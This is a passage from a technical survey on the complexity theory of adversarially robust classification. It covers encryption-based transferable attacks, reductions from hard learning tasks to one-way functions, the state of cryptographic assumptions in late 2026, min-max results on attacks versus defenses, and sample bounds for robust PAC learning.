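If an algorithm outputs 1 with probability p₁ on encryptions of 1 and p₀ on encryptions of 0, it guesses a random hidden bit correctly with probability

½·p₁ + ½·(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½·(p₁ − p₀).

The codebreaker's p₁ − p₀ is therefore 2γ. A secure scheme makes this difference negligible, so γ must be negligible too.

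### Noticing the attack would also break it

Now suppose that B flags the attacker's inputs and natural inputs at rates that differ by γ. Let p₀₁ be the probability that B flags an input with visible bit 0 and hidden bit 1, and define the other three probabilities in the same way. From the table, the attacker's flag rate minus the natural one is

¼(p₀₀ + p₀₁ + p₁₀ + p₁₁) − ½(p₀₀ + p₁₁) = ¼[(p₀₁ − p₀₀) + (p₁₀ − p₁₁)].

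Each difference in round brackets compares two inputs with the same visible bit that differ only in what the ciphertext encrypts. The two differences add up to 4γ in absolute value, so at least one of them is 2γ or more. The codebreaker writes the corresponding visible bit next to its ciphertext, passes the resulting input to B and uses the flag as its guess.

For example, if B flags 3% of natural inputs and 8% of the attacker's, then γ is 0.05 and one of the differences is at least 0.1. The codebreaker can then guess the hidden bit with probability at least 0.55. Its guess depends on which difference is the large one and whether a flag indicates 0 or 1, but a circuit can have those two bits built in. As before, the codebreaker generates B's samples itself.

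Both proofs extend to batches of queries. The detection proof replaces the queries one at a time, as the 2024 proof does, which divides the codebreaker's advantage by the number of queries.

The attacker needs only one sample and one encryption. It knows the correct answer to its own query because it chose the hidden bit. Both proofs hold against defenders with any polynomial number of samples and gates, unlike the error bound for the 2024 task of Głuch and colleagues.

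### Adding an attack to any task

This task arguably involves no learning, since everyone knows the right model in advance. Gluch and colleagues' second construction starts from any task with two possible answers and adds something to the inputs so that the new task has a transferable attack.

Take a classifier that decides whether a photo x shows a cat, with answer h(x) = 1 for yes and 0 for no. The new task attaches two fields to every photo, a public key and an encryption of 0. A natural input is (pk, x, Enc(pk, 0)), and the correct answer for an input (pk, x, c) is

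h′(pk, x, c) = h(x) ⊕ Dec(sk, c),

where ⊕ is exclusive or. An input with the wrong public key again has the answer 0.

The answer for every natural photo stays the same, because its ciphertext decrypts to 0 and h(x) ⊕ 0 = h(x). A cat photo still has the answer 1 and a dog photo 0. The new task is exactly as learnable as the old one. A learner for the old task works on the new one by ignoring the extra fields. Someone with a learner for the new task can generate a key pair, attach encryptions of 0 to ordinary photos, and use that learner on the old task.

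The attacker takes a natural input, leaves the photo and the key unchanged, and replaces the ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit b. If b = 0, the result is another natural input. If b = 1, the correct answer flips, so for a cat photo it becomes 0.

A classifier that ignores the ciphertext and gets 99% of natural photos right is correct on 99% of the attacker's inputs when b = 0 and 1% when b = 1. Its average accuracy is exactly 50%, the same as a perfect photo classifier would score.

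No other efficient defender does noticeably better. If one did, then for some version of the photo task and some photo x*, it would be right with probability at least 1/2 + γ over the choice of keys and b. A codebreaker can have x* and its answer h(x*) built in. It attaches the target ciphertext to x*, runs the defender, and takes the exclusive or of the defender's answer and h(x*). The result is b whenever the defender is right. For example, if x* shows a cat and the defender answers 0, the codebreaker guesses that the ciphertext encrypts a 1.

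The codebreaker doesn't need to be able to recognize cats, because it uses only one photo and its answer. It can create the defender's training samples in a similar way, by attaching fresh encryptions of 0 to a suitable built-in set of photos and answers. The set can be built in because the photos and answers don't depend on the key.

Detection works as in the first task. Half of the attacker's inputs are natural, so if the defender's flag rates differ by γ overall, then for some photo they differ by at least 2γ between encryptions of 1 and encryptions of 0, which would again break the scheme.

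### Why the assumption is weaker

Every fully homomorphic scheme is also a public-key scheme, so assuming that public-key encryption exists is no stronger than assuming that fully homomorphic encryption does. The evidence that it is a weaker assumption comes from collision-resistant hashing. A hash function compresses long strings into short ones, so some strings must share an output. It is collision-resistant if no efficient algorithm can find two strings that do.

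Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky (2005), in *Sufficient Conditions for Collision-Resistant Hashing*, showed how to build such a function from any encryption scheme that allows encrypted values to be added. In the version for bits, somebody fills a table with random bits, encrypts every entry, and publishes the result. The table has 100 rows and one column for each bit of the input string. To hash a string, one adds up, in each row, the encrypted entries in the columns where the string has a 1. The output is 100 ciphertexts, however long the string is. If each ciphertext has 10,000 bits, a string of two million bits shrinks to half its length.

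Suppose someone finds two strings with the same output. Identical ciphertexts decrypt to identical bits, so in every row, the hidden entries at the positions where the strings differ must XOR to 0. If the positions are chosen without any knowledge of the table, this happens with probability 2^(−100). Anyone who finds collisions more often must have learned something about the encrypted entries.

Homomorphic encryption therefore gives collision-resistant hashing, which ordinary public-key encryption apparently does not, at least not by the usual methods. Mahmoody and Mohammed (2015), in *On the Power of Hierarchical Identity-Based Encryption*, proved that no fully black-box construction gets such hash functions even from a more powerful kind of encryption, in which a person's name can serve as a public key. A fully black-box construction uses the encryption scheme without relying on how it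 works internally, and its security proof treats attackers the same way. So no fully black-box construction gets fully homomorphic encryption from public-key encryption.

This rules out only one style of construction, although a very common one, and it concerns public-key encryption in general. Ishai and colleagues point out that cryptographers already know how to get collision-resistant hashing from all the major specific assumptions behind public-key encryption. If the new task uses Regev's scheme, it rests on learning with errors, as most homomorphic encryption does. The practical gain is a wider choice of encryption schemes, including Goldwasser–Micali, whose security follows from the quadratic residuosity assumption behind the 2018 task.

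The assumption can be weaker still, because the first task doesn't need a public key. The natural inputs can be (y, Enc(sk, y)) for a scheme with only a secret key. The attacker takes one of its samples and replaces the visible bit with a random one. The defender's samples are encryptions of known bits, and a good secret-key scheme stays secure against someone who has those. Both proofs then work as before.

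One-way functions are enough to build such a scheme. Using a pseudorandom function F_k, the scheme encrypts y by picking a random string r and outputting r and F_k(r) ⊕ y. The photo construction also works with this scheme. All natural ciphertexts in that construction encrypt 0, but the attacker can turn one into an encryption of 1 by flipping its last bit.

### Who decides the correct answer?

An obvious objection is that a person looking at the attacked photo would see a cat, so a classifier that answered "cat" would seem to be right. The task counts that answer as wrong only because of a bit that nobody can read without the secret key.

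The objection is stronger than it may look, because an encryption of 1 never occurs among the natural inputs of the photo task, so the samples contain no information about the correct answer for such inputs. One could keep the natural inputs unchanged and define the correct answer as h(x) whatever the ciphertext hides. No learner could tell this task from the original using samples. But in the new task, a classifier that ignores the extra fields is as accurate on the attacker's inputs as on natural ones, so the attack no longer works.

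The same could be done to the first task by declaring the visible bit correct, but there is a better case for the hidden bit. The attacker's input (pk, y′, c) differs in at most one bit from (pk, y, c), a natural input with the answer y. By the standard for small changes, which keeps the answer of the original input, the answer here is y, as the task defines it. Some schemes would need an error-correcting code around the ciphertext, as in the 2019 tasks. In the toy scheme, for example, adding 48 to one number also changes the hidden bit, so a natural input with the other answer may be close by. The same standard conflicts with the answer the photo task treats as correct. Its attacker starts from a natural input with the answer h(x) and changes only the ciphertext, so the answer should still be h(x).

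It is also easy to think of cases where the right answer does depend on hidden content. For example, an email may have a harmless description and an encrypted attachment that determines whether the email is dangerous. A filter that has learned to rely on descriptions is like the bit-reading model. The recipient, who has the password, can find out that the filter was wrong. Decrypting a bit attached to a cat photo would not reveal a similar mistake, because the bit doesn't affect what the photo shows.

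The objection doesn't affect one part of the result in either task. Half of the attacker's inputs are of a kind that never occurs naturally, and no efficient defender can tell them apart from natural inputs, regardless of what counts as their correct answers. If the extra field in the photo task were unencrypted, a defender would immediately notice a 1 where natural inputs have a 0.

The photo construction also shows that a defense for one task may not extend to a slightly larger one. Gluch and colleagues describe a simple task in which the inputs are whole numbers and the correct answer is 1 for every number at or above an unknown threshold. A defender can flag the few numbers whose answers its samples don't determine, and this works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. If one adds the two fields to each input and changes the rule for correct answers to match, every efficient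 defender fails. So neither a simple rule with plenty of data nor an existing defense for part of the input guarantees a defense for the whole input. A guarantee must account for everything an input may contain and for what counts as correct on inputs that never occur naturally.

None of this makes the original task harder. The defense for the threshold task still works on plain numbers, and the attack on the photo classifier stops working once the extra fields are removed. An attack on ordinary photo classification would need something in the photos themselves to serve the same purpose as the ciphertext, and the construction gives no reason to think such a thing exists.

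## What a hard task implies for cryptography

Nearly all the hard tasks so far started from cryptography, the main exception being one Nakkiran built from a function that is hard on average. Two converse results limit the possibility that cryptography was only a convenient choice and that hard tasks could also arise without it. Degwekar and colleagues show how to turn a task whose robust classifiers are hard to learn into a one-way function, and Głuch and colleagues derive a related cryptographic object from any transferable attack.

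### From a hard task to a one-way function

The theorem of Degwekar and colleagues has two conditions:

- A classifier R exists that, for at least 90% of natural inputs, gives the right answer on every version within the attacker's reach.
- One efficient attacker P alters natural inputs so that every classifier an efficient learner outputs is right at most 60% of the time.

The proof compares P's outputs for the two classes. Let D₀′ and D₁′ be the distributions of P(x) when x comes from D₀ and D₁, respectively. R answers 1 on at least 90% of D₁′ and on at most 10% of D₀′. The statistical distance between D₀′ and D₁′ is the largest difference in the probability of answering 1 that any test can achieve with unlimited time, so it is at least 0.8. But an efficient test that achieved a difference of d would classify the attacked inputs correctly with probability ½ + ½d, so d can be at most 0.2.

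Degwekar and colleagues cite the remaining step as folklore. Let G be a function that takes random bits, uses one to pick a class b and others to draw x from D_b and run P, and outputs P(x). Suppose someone could efficiently invert G, meaning they could pick at random one of the bit strings that produce a given output. They could then classify an attacked input by inverting G on it and reading off b.

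If an attacked input comes from class 1 with probability p, the inverter also returns class 1 with probability p, so its answer is correct with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over all attacked inputs, this probability is at least ½ + ½ · 0.8² = 0.82. No efficient classifier exceeds 0.6 accuracy, so no efficient algorithm can invert G in this sense. A standard conversion then gives an ordinary one-way function.

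Because the task is random, G must also choose the task and output labeled samples along with P(x). A polynomial number of samples is enough, since Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed that a learner with unlimited time needs no more than that to find a robust classifier.

### The inputs must be easy to produce

G is useful only if it runs quickly, so there must be an efficient way to turn random bits into natural inputs. Degwekar and colleagues mention this condition in their proof outline but leave it out of the formal theorem.

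The theorem also requires that the task's inputs can be sampled efficiently. The task built from a function g that is hard on average meets both stated conditions, and it can be shown to exist without any assumption. If the theorem applied to this task, it would prove unconditionally that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P does not equal NP. The sampling requirement excludes the task because producing an input means computing g, which takes exponential time.

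Hard tasks with inputs that are easy to produce exist if and only if one-way functions exist. The pseudorandom-function task is such a task built from a one-way function, and the theorem shows that any such task gives a one-way function.

### When the task gives public-key encryption

D₀′ and D₁′ also resemble the ciphertexts of an encryption scheme. To encrypt a bit b, the sender draws x from D_b and sends P(x). The receiver decrypts with the robust classifier.

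For this to work as public-key encryption, the sender must be able to make new inputs of either class, and the receiver must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. The noisy-codeword task allows both. The receiver hides the sparse checks and publishes the full list of checks. To send a bit, the sender picks a codeword, flips all its bits if the message is 1, and adds the attacker's noise.

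In the pseudorandom-function task, the sender cannot produce a correctly labeled input for a new x, because that requires the key. Degwekar and colleagues call such samples evasive. When the data come from nature, the receiver also lacks a robust classifier, because nobody supplies one with the data. Degwekar and colleagues therefore claim only a weaker form of public-key encryption, and only for tasks with suitable properties.

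### The optimistic reading

Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if natural classification tasks produced public-key encryption, or even one-way functions. They therefore suggest that whenever a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, and that researchers have not yet discovered this algorithm. This is the fourth explanation on the 2018 list.

Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so any surprise has to be about the particular function G. It would be more surprising if data that nobody designed to hide anything turned out to hide a bit this well. But it is conceivable, since engineers studied how to decode noisy codewords to make communication reliable, and that problem later turned out to give public-key encryption.

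Degwekar and colleagues note that their converse covers only tasks where one attacker defeats every learner. They also consider a less demanding notion of hardness, in which the attacker may query the classifier it is attacking and must make it fail at least 40% of the time. A known game-theoretic argument then gives, for every time limit T, one attacker that defeats all classifiers running in time T. But this attacker may need more time than T, say T². If T is a million steps, the function G built from the attacker could take a trillion steps to compute and resist only inverters that take a million, which would make G useless for cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues know of no way to get one-way functions from this kind of hardness.

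Most practical attacks are tuned to a particular model, so they are closer to this weaker notion. Therefore, even under the optimistic reading, every efficiently learned classifier could have a weakness that somebody can find, though no single attack would work on all of them.

### Transferable attacks and EFID pairs

Głuch and colleagues consider an attacker that can send any natural-looking input. They show that a transferable attack gives an EFID pair, meaning two distributions that are efficiently samplable, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable. Goldreich showed in 1990 that such pairs exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do.

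Their version fixes the circuit sizes. Suppose circuits of size S_A can learn the task to error ε, and an attacker of size S_A has a transferable attack against defenders of size S_B, where S_B is at least S_A. Then there are two distributions that circuits of size S_A can sample and circuits of size S_B cannot tell apart.

The obvious candidates for a pair of distributions that are computationally indistinguishable but statistically far apart are a natural batch of queries and a batch from the attacker. They are indistinguishable because the attack is undetectable. They are far apart because a learner of size S_A produces a model that rarely gets more than a 2ε fraction of a natural batch wrong, but the learner is also small enough to count as one of the defenders, so its model usually gets more than a 2ε fraction of the attacker's batch wrong. Someone who knew the correct answers could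 therefore tell the batches apart by counting the model's mistakes. In the task built with homomorphic encryption, this test gives a statistical distance of close to 0.9.

A hard task doesn't automatically give a pseudorandom generator. Goldreich's construction needs a procedure that makes samples from random bits alone, while the circuits here also draw samples from the task. Głuch and colleagues say it is unclear whether a generator follows.

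A variant of the 2026 task suggests that a hard task doesn't imply cryptography in general. In the secret-key version of the task, a natural input consists of a bit y, a random string r, and F_k(r) ⊕ y, where F_k is a pseudorandom function. The variant replaces F_k with a truly random table that has one entry for every r. The learner still reads y, and the attacker still replaces y with a random bit. A defender can recover the original y only if the same r appeared in its samples, which practically never happens when r has 200 bits.

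The attack therefore works against any defender with a feasible number of samples, even one with unlimited computing time, and it needs no assumption. If every transferable attack gave a pseudorandom generator, the existence of this one would prove that generators exist and that P does not equal NP. The obstacle to building a generator from it is again that the task cannot be sampled efficiently, since its table has 2^200 entries. Tasks that can be drawn efficiently from random bits do not have this obstacle.

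### Where the assumptions stand in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, nobody had published a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers that breaks any of the assumptions behind these tasks. Quantum computers are a different matter:

| Task | Assumption | Could a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor generator (2018) | Quadratic residuosity | Yes, by factoring N |
| Pseudorandom function in a code (2019) | One-way functions | No known way |
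| Function that is hard on average (2019) | None | No |
| Noisy codewords (2019) | Learning parity with noise, or LWE | No known way |
| Homomorphic encryption (2024) | Approximating shortest vectors in unstructured lattices | No known way |
| Label next to its encryption (2026) | Public-key encryption, or only one-way functions | Depends on the scheme |

The theorems are about the number of ordinary logic gates a computation needs, so a quantum algorithm would not make them false. But a defender with a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's 1994 algorithm to factor N in the 2018 task and classify the attacked inputs correctly.

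On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics.

The standards are meant to replace older public-key systems, which rely on factoring and discrete logarithms, so the weaknesses are probably in those systems. That would make the 2018 task the most exposed of the group, along with the 2026 task if it uses Goldwasser–Micali encryption, but the announcement doesn't say whether factoring is involved. Even a weakness that matters a great deal for keys of a fixed length can leave the theorem intact, because only a polynomial-time algorithm would refute the assumption. Factoring algorithms much faster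 than exponential have existed for decades, and cryptographers responded by using longer keys.

**One-way functions.** The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, takes time exponential in n. According to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, and a simpler proof followed within about a month.

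None of the tasks here assumes the hypothesis. They need problems that take more than polynomial time, and the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial. The refutation does matter for one-way functions, because inverting a function can be written as a 3-SAT problem with about one variable per gate. But for a function with 1,000 input bits and 100,000 gates, trying every input takes 2^1000 steps. An algorithm that takes 2^(100,000/c) steps is faster only if c is more than 100, and the new methods improve the exponent very slowly. They mainly threaten functions with very small circuits, and they don't invert even those in polynomial time.

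The same method also gives slightly subexponential attacks on structured versions of LWE that run on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives an attack with running time 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N measures the size of the problem. For N = 1,000,000, √log N is about 4.5 with base-2 logarithms. Smart does not claim a practical attack.

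Anthropic's quantum algorithm from November is a much bigger step in theory. For structured lattices of fixed rank, CIRG gives its running time as n^(O(log n)), where n is the degree, which measures the size of each structured block. If we ignore the constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the running time from 2^100 to 2^121, whereas it would double the exponent of an exponential-time attack. But the constants are enormous, and CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

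Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concluded that we can no longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers. In an update, which Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the scaling with rank.

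The algorithm doesn't affect the 2024 theorem, which relies on unstructured lattices, but practical homomorphic encryption mostly uses structured ones because they are faster. If the task used such a scheme, a defender with a quantum computer might eventually be able to decrypt the queries. Even this would not contradict a theorem about polynomial-time defenders, because the algorithm's running time, n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial.

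CIRG reports that other results from Anthropic strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The joint announcement is also mildly reassuring. The most practical attacks on structured lattices essentially ignore the structure (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), so a practical attack on unstructured lattices would probably have affected the NIST standards too.

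*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu and two coauthors, 2026) makes some progress on plain LWE with an algorithm that takes time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). Even when n is a million, ln ln n is only about 2.6, so this is barely faster than exponential. The proof applies when the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors are very small, or when the modulus is larger and the errors are polynomial in n. The 2019 task has modulus n³ and tolerates errors of nearly n², so neither case covers an attacker whose errors grow as a power of n.

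*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) comes closer to a quantum attack on LWE. Known conversions turn LWE into the problem of finding a secret from polynomially many quantum states. The new algorithm solves a version of that problem, but it needs more than polynomially many states. Turning this into an attack on LWE would require an algorithm that needs fewer states or a conversion that supplies more.

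### If an assumption failed

Breaking one of these assumptions would remove a proof and, in most cases, also give the defender a way to win. In the 2018 task, anyone who could factor N would have the trapdoor. In the 2026 task, a defender who could decrypt would read the hidden bit and answer correctly. In the 2024 task, however, such a defender would detect the attack but give just as many wrong answers.

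A learning task might remain hard even if the assumption behind its hardness proof is false. For example, the proof for the 2018 task would fail if someone found a fast way to decide quadratic residuosity without factoring. But the robust classifier has to compute square roots, and the new method might not help with that.

The broader conclusion, that robust learning is computationally infeasible for some tasks, doesn't depend on the hardness of factoring or lattice problems. If all public-key encryption were broken but one-way functions still existed, the pseudorandom-function task and the secret-key version of the 2026 task would still be hard.

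If one-way functions didn't exist either, the theorem of Degwekar and colleagues would help the learner. For a task with efficiently samplable inputs and a 99% robust classifier, the statistical distance is at least 0.98. Against any given efficient attacker, a learner could then invert G efficiently, at least for infinitely many input lengths, and classify about ½ + ½ · 0.98² = 98% of the attacked inputs correctly. Because the inverter depends on the attacker, this wouldn't give one model that resists every attack, but no single efficient attack could defeat all efficient learners. Nakkiran's task would still be hard, because its hardness proof uses no assumption, but nobody could efficiently produce its inputs.

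## When a task has an attack and when it has a defense

The tasks built from encryption have transferable attacks by design. For other classification tasks, it is usually unclear whether an attack or a defense exists. Two general theorems establish that every learnable classification task has at least one of the two, provided that one side has a much larger computing budget.

### Attack, defense or watermark

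Głuch and colleagues proved in 2024 that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack, an adversarial defense or a watermark. An adversarial defense is a published model with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. Every attacker within a given budget must either fail to fool the model or change how often the rule raises a flag. A watermark lets the maker of a model prove that others are using it. The maker can produce natural-looking queries that anyone relying on the model answers badly, while someone who trained a separate model with a large enough budget answers them well.

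If the larger party has S gates, the watermark and the defense work against opponents with slightly fewer than √S gates. The attack works against opponents with up to S gates.

Gluch and colleagues observed in 2026 that a watermark already contains a transferable attack. The maker can keep the model private and send only the queries. A small opponent who answers them badly with the model in hand can do no better without it. Three options therefore become two, but the resulting guarantees are poor. An attack that causes 10% errors may change a defender's flag rate by up to 80 percentage points, which is hardly hidden. The 2026 paper gives a new proof with better numbers:

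| Proof | Errors the attack causes | Change in flag rate under the attack | Errors the defense allows | Change in flag rate if the defense allows more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, without watermarks | at least 10% | up to 80 points | up to 44% | at least 0.0005 points |
| 2026 | at least 10% | under 1 point | under 25% | at least 0.005 points |

The second row gives the 2026 theorem for tasks learnable to error ε = 0.01. For general ε below 1/25, the attack causes an error of at least 10ε and changes flag rates by less than ε. The defense keeps errors below 25ε or changes the flag rate by at least ε²/2.

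### One defender for all attackers

If a task has no transferable attack, then every attacker fails against some defender. This doesn't guarantee a defense, because a single defense has to withstand every attacker, and each attacker may fail against a different defender.

In a small example with two attackers and two defenders, the entries are the defender's score:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
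| Attacker 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the two attackers beats one defender and loses to the other, and they beat different defenders. A defender who chooses between the two columns by a fair coin toss scores 1/2 on average against either attacker. An attacker can hold either defender to that same average by choosing between the two attacks in the same way.

Von Neumann proved in his min-max theorem of 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a balance. If both players may choose at random, the best average score is the same whichever player has to reveal their probabilities first. This score is the value of the game.

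Gluch and colleagues apply the theorem to a game between all attackers and all defenders with at most m gates. An attacker produces one input, and a defender gives it an answer and decides whether to flag it. For ε = 0.01, the defender's score is, up to a factor very close to 1,

P/0.9 + Δ/0.01,

where P is the probability that the answer is correct, and Δ is how much more often the defender flags the attacker's inputs than natural ones. A defender that flags them less often can have the difference counted the other way round.

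If the value of the game is below 1, the attacker has a mixture that keeps every defender's score below 1. Once the defender chooses the better direction for Δ, neither term in the score is negative, so P is below 0.9 and Δ is below 0.01. The mixture is therefore a transferable attack that causes an error rate above 10% and changes flag rates by less than one percentage point.

If the value is at least 1, some mixture of defenders scores at least 0.99 against every attacker. The missing 0.01 allows for approximations.

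### Why the mixture costs about the square

The best mixture might involve too many circuits for a party with limited computation to use. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a mixture of a small number of circuits is nearly as good.

Their bound follows from a sampling argument. Suppose we draw k attackers from the best mixture and use each equally often. Against any one defender, the probability that the average score exceeds the mixture's expected score by more than a fraction γ of the range of possible scores is at most e^(−2γ²k). With N defenders, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most N·e^(−2γ²k), which is below 1 once k exceeds ln N/(2γ²). Some selection of k attackers therefore stays within this margin against all N defenders. The same argument applies to mixtures of defenders.

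A description of a circuit with m gates lists what each gate computes and which two wires feed it. This takes a number of bits proportional to log m for each gate, so ln N grows like m log m, and so does k. A circuit that plays the mixture has to contain all k circuits, each with up to m gates, so it has roughly m² log m gates, which explains the quadratic gap.

The constants are large. At ε = 0.01, a score can range from about −100 to 101, and the proof allows an approximation error of only 0.005. The formula then requires about 8 × 10⁸ · ln N circuits. For m = 1,000, ln N is around 17,000, so the mixture contains about 10¹³ circuits and 10¹⁶ gates, while m² is only 10⁶.

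The proof also gives no practical way to find the mixture, since the game has about e^17,000 rows. Because the game differs for each input length, a task might have an attack at some lengths and a defense at others. The formal theorem guarantees only that one of the two works for about half of all lengths, in a limiting sense.

### Turning the mixture into a published model

A mixture of defenders that scores well is not yet an adversarial defense, which has to publish a model that is accurate on natural inputs. Gluch and colleagues build one as follows:

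1. Train an ordinary model f and publish it. With probability at least 99%, its error is below 1%.
2. Draw a defender B from the mixture, together with its training samples, and keep the draw private.
3. Toss a coin and keep the result private too.
4. On heads, flag an input whenever B considers it suspicious. On tails, flag it whenever B's answer differs from f's.

First, suppose the attacker only forwards natural inputs. No defender can distinguish these from natural inputs, so Δ is 0 and the score of at least 0.99 must come from correct answers. This makes P at least 0.891, so B is wrong on at most 10.9% of natural inputs. The model f is wrong on at most 2%, counting the 1% chance that training fails, so B and f disagree on at most 12.9% of natural inputs.

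Now take an attacker whose inputs change the flag rate by less than 0.00005. Each check is used only half the time, so neither can react to the attack by 0.0001 or more. This has two consequences:

- B's suspicion adds at most 0.01 to its score. P/0.9 is then at least 0.98, and B is wrong on at most 11.8% of the attacker's inputs.
- B and f disagree on at most 12.91% of the attacker's inputs, barely more than on natural ones.

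Whenever f is wrong, either B is wrong too or the two disagree. So f is wrong on at most 11.8% + 12.91% ≈ 24.7% of the attacker's inputs, just under the 25% in the theorem.

In the game, the attackers never see a model, whereas here the attacker can study f. Seeing f helps the attacker little, because an attacker in the game could train such a model for itself. Training takes up to a quarter of the m gates, so the defense holds against attackers limited to the remaining three quarters of the gates. These attackers still don't know which B the defender drew.

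The argument needs each input to have only one correct label. Two accurate models then agree on most natural inputs, so extra disagreement suggests mistakes. If inputs had many valid answers, f and B could both be right yet differ almost every time, and the second check would constantly raise flags even without an attack. Gluch and colleagues construct a task with many valid answers that has neither an attack nor a defense when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. For classification, it is an open question whether a smaller gap would be enough.

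### How much the theorem promises

The defense is weak. A model with 1% error on natural inputs may be wrong on almost a quarter of the attacker's inputs, while random guessing would be wrong on half of them.

If the model does worse than that, the definition guarantees only a change of 0.00005 in the flag rate, or one flag in 20,000 inputs. If the rule flags 5% of natural inputs, distinguishing that rate from 5.005% at three standard errors takes about 170 million queries, and even then the defender doesn't know which queries were bad. The definition also doesn't limit how many natural inputs the rule may flag. The 2024 definition was stricter here, since it required a defense to flag natural inputs rarely and attacks often.

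The construction does somewhat better than the theorem guarantees when an attack is very successful. If f were wrong on all of the attacker's inputs, B would disagree with f whenever B was right. The same inequalities then give a change in the flag rate of at least 0.4 percentage points, about 80 times the guaranteed minimum.

Gluch and colleagues call the result good news whether a defense exists or no defender with the given budget can resist the attack. In the second case, they argue, there is no point in trying harder. But the attack in the theorem may need about the square of the defenders' budget, so a defender with the attacker's budget might still succeed.

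Głuch and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for defenders. Against an attacker with budget T, a budget of about T² is enough whenever a defense exists, and if a defense with that budget fails, this is evidence that the task has a transferable attack. The second half of the rule needs care because the theorem guarantees only that some circuit of that size works, so a particular defense that fails may have been the wrong one.

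### Defenses for simple classes of rules

For some tasks, researchers can construct a much stronger defense than the general theorem guarantees. These tasks have a low VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

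Threshold rules, which answer 1 for every number at or above some cut-off, have VC dimension one. A threshold rule can give any single number either answer, but none answers 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. Rules that divide a circle in half, as in the 2024 task, have VC dimension two.

In the threshold task, the defender flags any number whose label its samples don't determine. To check a new number x, it tries to fit a threshold to its samples twice, once with x labeled 0 and once with x labeled 1, and flags x if both fits succeed. The true threshold and the defender's published threshold both fit the samples, so if they disagree about x, both fits succeed. The defender therefore flags every number that its published threshold gets wrong, however the attacker found it.

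However, the defender also flags some natural inputs. Gluch and colleagues show that it flags at most 3% of them when ε = 0.01 and the chance of an unlucky sample is 1%. An attacker that fools the model on at least 10% of its inputs therefore raises the flag rate by at least 7 percentage points, compared with 0.005 in the general theorem.

Checking single inputs fails for some classes of low VC dimension. One example is the class of rules that answer 1 for one secret number and 0 for all others. This class also has VC dimension one, but the samples almost never contain the secret number. For nearly every new input, both labels are then consistent with the samples, so the defender would flag it.

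A defender that sees a large batch can do better. It can look for a rule that fits the samples but disagrees with the published model on a noticeable share of the batch. On a natural batch, such a rule almost certainly doesn't exist, because in a class of low VC dimension every rule that fits enough samples is correct on nearly all natural inputs. If the model is wrong on much of the batch, such a rule does exist, since the true rule fits the samples and disagrees with the model wherever the model is wrong.

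Głuch and colleagues state that every task of bounded VC dimension has a defense against attackers with unlimited computing power, and that the defender's size is polynomial in the VC dimension and 1/ε. The 2026 task with public-key encryption shows that, for fixed ε, this size bound can only be right if fitting a rule to samples is easy. The task has one rule for each pair of keys, and a class of 2^k rules can shatter at most k points, so its VC dimension is at most the total length of the keys in bits. But if the encryption is secure, no defender of polynomial size resists the attack on the task.

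A low VC dimension therefore guarantees a defense when the defender has enough samples and unlimited time, but not when the defender's computing power is limited.

### How many samples robust learning needs

When the attacker can only make small changes to natural inputs, the number of samples a learner needs is now known up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, consider a learner that knows which changes are allowed and has to be right on all allowed versions of most inputs. If some rule in a class of VC dimension d achieves this perfectly, then a number of samples proportional to

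(d + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough to reach error ε, except with probability δ. Ordinary learning already needs this many samples in the worst case, so robustness adds at most a constant factor, whatever changes are allowed.

The best earlier bound, by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro in 2019, could be exponential in d. They also showed that the obvious method, picking a rule from the class that is right on every sample and all its allowed changes, can fail completely, even when d is 1. This method is an idealized form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. For some classes, no learner that outputs a single rule from the class works.

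Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore use a majority vote. They choose a random subset of the samples, keeping each one with probability 1/2, and fit a rule to that subset by the obvious method. The vote combines the rules from all possible subsets.

We can bound the error by leaving out one sample at a time and taking the vote over the rest. If the vote gets some altered version of the missing sample wrong, at least half of the rules fitted without that sample must be wrong on that version, while every rule fitted with it is right. So a rule that is wrong on many such versions can only come from a subset that omits all the corresponding samples. Each additional omission halves the number of such subsets, and a class of VC dimension d has too few different patterns of mistakes to offset this. An attacker can therefore fool the vote on at most 60d of the left-out samples, regardless of the total number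 of samples. With d = 10 and 60,000 samples, the average error under attack is at most 1%.

This weakens the second explanation on the 2018 list, that identifying a robust classifier takes too much data. For a class of moderate VC dimension, robust learning never needs much more data than ordinary learning needs in the worst case. It can still need much more than ordinary learning does on a particular distribution, as in the example by Schmidt and colleagues.

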